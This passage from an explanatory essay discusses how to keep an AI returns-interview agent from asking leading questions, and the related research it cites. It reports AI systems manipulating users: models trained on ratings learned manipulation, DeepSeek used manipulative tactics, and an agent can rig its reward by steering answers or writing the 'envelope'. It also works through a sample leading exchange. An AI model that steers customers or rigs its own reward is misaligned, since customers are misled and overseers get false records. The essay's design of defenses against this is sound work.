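The most direct way to reduce steering is to make the interviewing agent's score independent of the customer's answers. The shop could have one agent collect a list of facts, such as when the customer first saw the crack, and have a separate program apply the refund rule.

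The split has to extend to training. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models trained on user ratings learned to manipulate users without being instructed to. If the shop trains its interviewer on ratings that customers give after hearing about their refund, the interviewer will still get better ratings when customers say "it arrived cracked" than when they say "I dropped it". The shop could collect the ratings before the decision, though customers might still prefer an agent that agrees with them.

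The shop could also leave the refund rule out of the AI interviewer's instructions, so that the interviewer isn't told which answers lead to a refund. This probably hides less than it seems to, because any modern language model can infer that shops refund phones that arrive broken. It could also make the interviews worse, since an interviewer without the rule may accept "last week" as the date of the crack when the refund depends on the exact day.

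Only indirect evidence supports either idea. Yue and colleagues found that adding a goal to DeepSeek's instructions changed its tactics, so removing one should help. But the model was fairly manipulative even without an added goal.

### Rewarding the truth

The shop could reward the agent for finding out what really happened, rather than rewarding every answer equally. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask questions that recover users' tastes in films. The researchers already had these tastes on file, in profiles that a language model had written from each user's film ratings.

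The researchers had a large model, Gemini 2.0, sort the items in each profile from general to specific and write a question about each one. They then deleted the items one by one, starting with the most specific. At each stage, they trained a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to take the remaining profile and produce the question that would restore the missing item.

In the test, the smaller model started with an empty profile and asked a simulated user up to ten questions. The researchers compared the rebuilt profile with the true one using ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, with 1 being a perfect match. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68. The model also learned to ask about genres and decades before directors and special effects.

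The model learned by copying good questions rather than by earning a reward. But the goal was to rebuild the true profile, and a dislike of comedies counted for as much as a love of them, so training gave the model no reason to favor either answer.

The method still leaves room for leading questions. The simulated user looks up each answer in the full profile and says "I don't know" if it isn't there. Wording can't sway such a user, so the model isn't penalized for asking leading questions. The simulated user would answer the sample question "Do you like action movies?" from the profile, but a person with no strong view might just say yes. Gemini had also seen the answers when it wrote the training questions, which makes them poor examples for teaching a model to ask without assuming anything.

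A reward for true answers can therefore discourage leading questions only if the people answering can be misled, as in a known-facts test. Even then, rewarding each correct record can favour the leading question, as it did in the earlier invented example once more than about 78 per cent of phones arrived cracked. The shop can avoid this by measuring the agent's accuracy separately for phones that arrived cracked and phones that didn't, then basing the reward on the average of the two. The neutral question then scores (90 + 95) / 2 = 92.5 per cent and the leading question scores (97 + 70) / 2 = 83.5 per cent, however many phones arrive cracked. But the shop needs volunteers for training as well as for audits, and the agent may learn habits that suit volunteers better than customers.

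### Scoring the answer the agent didn't influence

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to stop an agent from gaining by influencing an answer, even when its reward depends on that answer. In their example, an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. Suppose its task is instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put a note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

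The general method has four steps:

1. Choose a default policy, π₀. This is a fixed way of behaving, which the agent doesn't have to follow.
2. For each possible environment, work out what answers the default policy would get.
3. Treat those answers as the correct ones for that environment.
4. Let the agent act as it likes, but use what it observes only as evidence about which environment it is in.

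In the notation used earlier, the probability of each reward function becomes

P(R | μ) = Σ P(*h* | π₀, μ) · P(R | *h*), summed over all possible histories.

The agent's own policy, π, doesn't appear, so the agent cannot rig the result by choosing its actions.

Armstrong and colleagues tried this on the grid with the two parents. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was whatever she would say. The table shows each agent's reward by that standard.

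| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The ordinary agent's first two results were described earlier. In those cases, the counterfactual agent already knew what the mother would say, so it went straight to the money in the first and to the stethoscope in the second. In the third case, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. That result partly follows from the scoring, since the researchers judged both agents by the mother's answer and only one was designed to aim for it. The second result doesn't have this problem, because the parents agreed.

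For the returns agent, the default policy could be to send only one message, "Tell me what happened with the phone". The correct record would be whatever the customer would have replied to it. If the agent instead asked "So it arrived cracked, didn't it?", it would gain nothing from a "yes" unless the customer would also have reported that the phone arrived cracked in reply to the default message.

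Nobody can observe what a customer would have said without the agent's influence. A practical approach would be to ask every customer the default question before the agent writes anything, and forbid the agent to overwrite the reply. This is only a proposal, and many replies won't mention when the crack appeared.

Someone also has to choose the default question. If the shop chose "Was it cracked when you opened the box?", the agent would estimate the answer to a leading question. Even with a neutral question, the correct record would include any lies and mistakes in the customer's reply. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The shop would have to decide whether a sympathetic greeting is part of the question, and whether the customer should see the refund policy first.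 It couldn't freely revise these choices later, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

### Starting with the person's own account

In free recall, a person describes everything they remember in their own words before the interviewer asks about anything specific, so the interviewer can't have suggested the details they mention at this stage.

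Spot, a chatbot for reporting harassment and discrimination at work, uses this approach. Its makers based it on the cognitive interview, a method psychologists developed for questioning witnesses. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, tested a research version on 127 people, who watched a short video in which a man hints that he will support a woman's promotion if she goes on a date with him. The chatbot told participants not to guess, to report everything, and to say when they didn't remember or understand something. After asking for a full account, it followed up using their own words, for example with "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike."

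| Reporting tool | Correct details | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire with general follow-up questions | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot with the same general questions | 15.8 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot with follow-ups on the person's own words | 17.9 | 1.5 |

For the total number of correct details, only the difference between the last tool and the single open question was statistically significant by the usual test. The last tool's clearest advantage was in descriptions of people and the setting, where it drew out about twice as many details as the next best tool. The paper also says this tool produced the fewest mistakes, but the paper's averages show fewer for the open question.

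The paper discloses that the company behind Spot funded the research and that one of the researchers co-created the product. Spot still advertises the cognitive interview as the basis of the product in *The Secret to Better HR Investigations?* (2025), although the commercial version has changed since the experiment. The experiment included no human interviewer and no leading questions, so it gives some support to following up on people's own words, but none to the paper's claim that a well-made chatbot of this kind is "not prone to suggestibility".

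An early account can also help a person remember the event later. Dando and Adam showed 90 people a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered a fixed series of questions from a chatbot called ChatCharlie, and another third answered similar questions from a person. The rest gave no early account. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

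| First account | Correct details a week later | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 88.9% |
| Human interviewer | 52.5 | 4.4 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 85.2% |

Both early accounts clearly helped, and the two groups that gave them didn't differ significantly in correct details. When the later interviewer asked specific questions, the ChatCharlie group made more errors than the group questioned by a person, but no more than people who had given no early account. The paper also says that early accounts reduced invented details, but its table shows the most invented details in the group with a human interviewer and the fewest in the group with no early account. Either the text or the table must be wrong.

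An early account might protect against steering, because people accept suggestions mainly when they are uncertain, and someone who remembers more should be uncertain less often. The experiment doesn't show this, since none of its interviews was designed to mislead people. The shop could ask for an account as soon as a customer reports a crack, before they talk to the agent. But free recall takes effort, and some customers will type only "it's cracked".

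### Asking for a specific detail

If the customer's account doesn't say when the crack appeared, the agent has to ask. American hospitals have detailed rules for a similar situation. When a doctor's notes are unclear, a records specialist may send the doctor a question, known as a query, and the reply can affect how much the hospital earns. ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), from two professional associations for people who work with medical records, set out how to do this without leading the doctor:

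- The title must not suggest a diagnosis. "Respiratory status" is acceptable, but "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure" is not.
- The query must not mention payment or quality scores.
- The query has to give the evidence, say where in the record it comes from, and leave out any interpretation. If the record gives a heart rate of 120, the query should say so and not call it "tachycardia", the medical term for a fast heartbeat.
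- A multiple-choice query must let the doctor give an answer that isn't on the list, and must not highlight any option.
- A yes-or-no query may not introduce a new diagnosis.
- Nobody may repeat a query just to get a different answer.

Queries written by language models have to meet the same standards. If an automated query doesn't get the desired reply, staff can't send another by hand just to override the doctor. The guidelines also warn that a tool's training or design may lead it to prioritize payment over clinical accuracy.

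One of the examples closely resembles the returns agent's question. A hospital needs to know whether a patient already had pneumonia on arrival, so the query reads, "Was the pneumonia present on admission?" The options are "yes", "no" and "unable to determine", and the third is required for this kind of question. The returns agent might similarly ask, "When you first took the phone out of the box, was the screen cracked, was it not cracked, or are you not sure?"

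The guidelines are less strict about multiple-choice queries, which may name a single diagnosis as long as they also offer "other". One example offers only "chronic respiratory failure" and "other explanation". A doctor can check that suggestion against the patient's chart, but a customer offered only "it arrived cracked" and "other" would probably take it as a hint. The guidelines present no evidence that following them reduces false diagnoses, so they are best seen as the experience of people who have long dealt with this kind of incentive.

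Offering "I'm not sure" as an answer can create a new convenient fact. If the shop rejects every uncertain claim, an agent scored on refund costs does better when customers say they aren't sure, and could push them towards saying so. The shop therefore needs to ensure that this answer doesn't affect the agent's score either.

The agent also has to react to what the customer says. In the robbery experiment, the chatbot's feedback increased false memories, which is a good reason for the shop to avoid feedback that favours an answer. The experiment doesn't show which neutral phrase works best, but the shop could have the agent say "Thanks, I've noted that" after every answer about the cause of the crack. It can still say sorry about the broken phone, since that doesn't favour any cause. Customers may find the neutral replies cold and say less.

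### Approved questions and interview guides

The shop could also give the agent a fixed script. Julia Shaw, one of Spot's creators, told the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, that a scripted interview suits a chatbot because people are bad at sticking to scripts. A script also lets the shop check the wording once, before any customer sees it. But if the check missed a leading question such as "How badly did the courier damage it?", the script would mislead thousands of customers in the same way.

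A script can also miss facts that a more flexible interviewer would find. Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, using a bank of 655 psychiatric intake questions taken from clinicians' forms. Each interviewer could ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions to establish ten yes-or-no facts.

| How the interviewer chose questions | Facts recovered, all patients | Guarded patients who gave short answers |
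|---|---|---|
| At random from the bank | 51.7% | 26.5% |
| In a fixed, clinically sensible order | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o picked the next question from the bank | 95.4% | 89.0% |

The fixed sequence did well with most patients, but with guarded ones it asked about a topic once and moved on, while GPT-4o could return to the topic with a different question. The results come from only four patient profiles, and GPT-4o models also played the patients and judged the transcripts.

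The clinicians who advised the researchers wanted a bank of approved questions because a model writing its own might ask something unsafe or misleading. That seems sensible, but the researchers didn't compare the bank with freely written questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety the bank adds or how much information it loses. A bank also can't stop an agent from steering through its choice of questions. The shop's agent could always ask about the dented parcel and never about the cycling trip. The shop could pair such questions and require the agent to ask both or neither.

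An interview guide is a compromise between a script and free questioning. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform used in the comparison by Guven and colleagues. The researcher writes the main questions and can require the system to ask them word for word. One model writes follow-up questions, using any examples the researcher provides. Another can reword a main question to fit the conversation, but only where the researcher allows it. Others check whether the person has already answered, refused to answer, or had enough follow-ups.

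A written guide keeps the main questions comparable across interviews, but an agent with a stake in the answers could still steer through the follow-ups. The platform can also randomly assign people to different wordings, which would let the shop check whether a question is leading before relying on the answers. The drawback is that someone has to write and test the guide.

### People who hold back unless asked

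A common objection to open questions is that some people withhold important facts unless the interviewer asks about them directly. The simulated patients designed by Shi and colleagues did not mention self-harm unless asked directly, and the guarded patients in the question-bank experiment often disclosed facts only after a follow-up question. A customer who dropped their phone also has a reason not to mention it, since the admission could count against them.

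The interviewer should therefore ask directly, even though a direct question is mildly leading. "Did the phone have any falls or knocks after you got it?" introduces a fall that the customer may not have mentioned. The interviewer can reduce this effect by asking the question only after free recall, asking every customer and not just the ones it doubts, and also asking about damage on delivery. Pairing the questions doesn't remove the suggestion, but it keeps the interview from suggesting only one explanation. The record should also show that the answer came from a direct question.

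Repeating a question is riskier. Persistence worked with the guarded patients, but they answered from a fixed profile, whereas real people may change a true answer under pressure. The agent can reasonably try again if someone changes the subject without answering, but asking again after a "no" or "I don't know" implies that the answer was wrong. ACDIS/AHIMA similarly allow another query when there is new evidence or a detail is missing, but not when the aim is to wear the doctor down.

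How far an interviewer should press depends on which mistake is worse. A clinician who hears a vague "not really" about suicidal thoughts should probably ask again, because missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. A phone refund doesn't justify the same pressure. Better wording won't stop a customer who is determined to lie, so the shop needs photographs for those cases.

### Keeping the source of each detail

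The guidelines for hospital queries also cover spoken questions. Staff have to log the date and time, the people involved, the evidence they presented and where it came from, the question, any options they offered, and the doctor's reply. Anyone who reads the log can judge whether the question was leading.

The shop could keep the same information for every fact that affects a refund. The rule against interpretation would also apply, so "it might have been cracked" shouldn't become "customer confirms", just as a heart rate of 120 shouldn't become "tachycardia". A simple program could check that each quotation in the note appears word for word in the chat, and identify whether the agent or the customer mentioned the detail first. It wouldn't detect if the agent had left out an inconvenient sentence, so the note should link to the full chat.

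These records are longer, contain more personal information, and help only if someone reads them. No one has tested whether they lead to better decisions. Still, they preserve evidence, and a customer's approval of a summary can't replace that evidence because people who are unsure may approve a false summary.

### Rewriting a leading exchange

Suppose a customer writes only that their screen is cracked and they want a refund. The table shows what the returns agent might say now and after the shop adopts these measures.

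| Stage | Leading version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "How disappointing, to open a new phone and find that! So it arrived cracked, didn't it?" | "I'm sorry about the screen. Please tell me everything you remember about the phone since you got it. Don't guess. It's fine if you don't know something." |
| Follow-up | "Thanks, that's really helpful. Was the box damaged too?" | "Thanks, I've noted that. You mentioned a dent in the box and a bike ride. Tell me more about each of them." |
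| Specific question | None | "When you first took the phone out of the box, was the screen cracked, was it not cracked, or are you not sure?" |
| Record | "Customer confirms damage in transit." | "Customer noticed the crack three days after delivery. Mentioned a dented box and a bike ride before the agent did. Asked whether the screen was cracked, not cracked or not sure out of the box, customer replied: 'Not sure, it had the plastic film on.'" |

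In the leading version, the customer says "I think so" to the first question and "a bit, maybe" to the second, and never gets a chance to mention the bike ride. In the rewritten version, the customer brings up both possible causes, and the agent asks about each in the same words. The agent would then thank the customer in the same way whether they described a fall from the bike or a crushed parcel.

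The rewritten interview takes longer and doesn't establish when the screen cracked, because the customer doesn't know. The shop then has to decide how to handle uncertain claims. It could inspect the phone, ask for photographs of the box, or have a fixed policy. In the earlier example, half of the 100 unsure customers were right that their phones had arrived cracked, so either refunding or refusing all of them would be the wrong decision in 50 cases.
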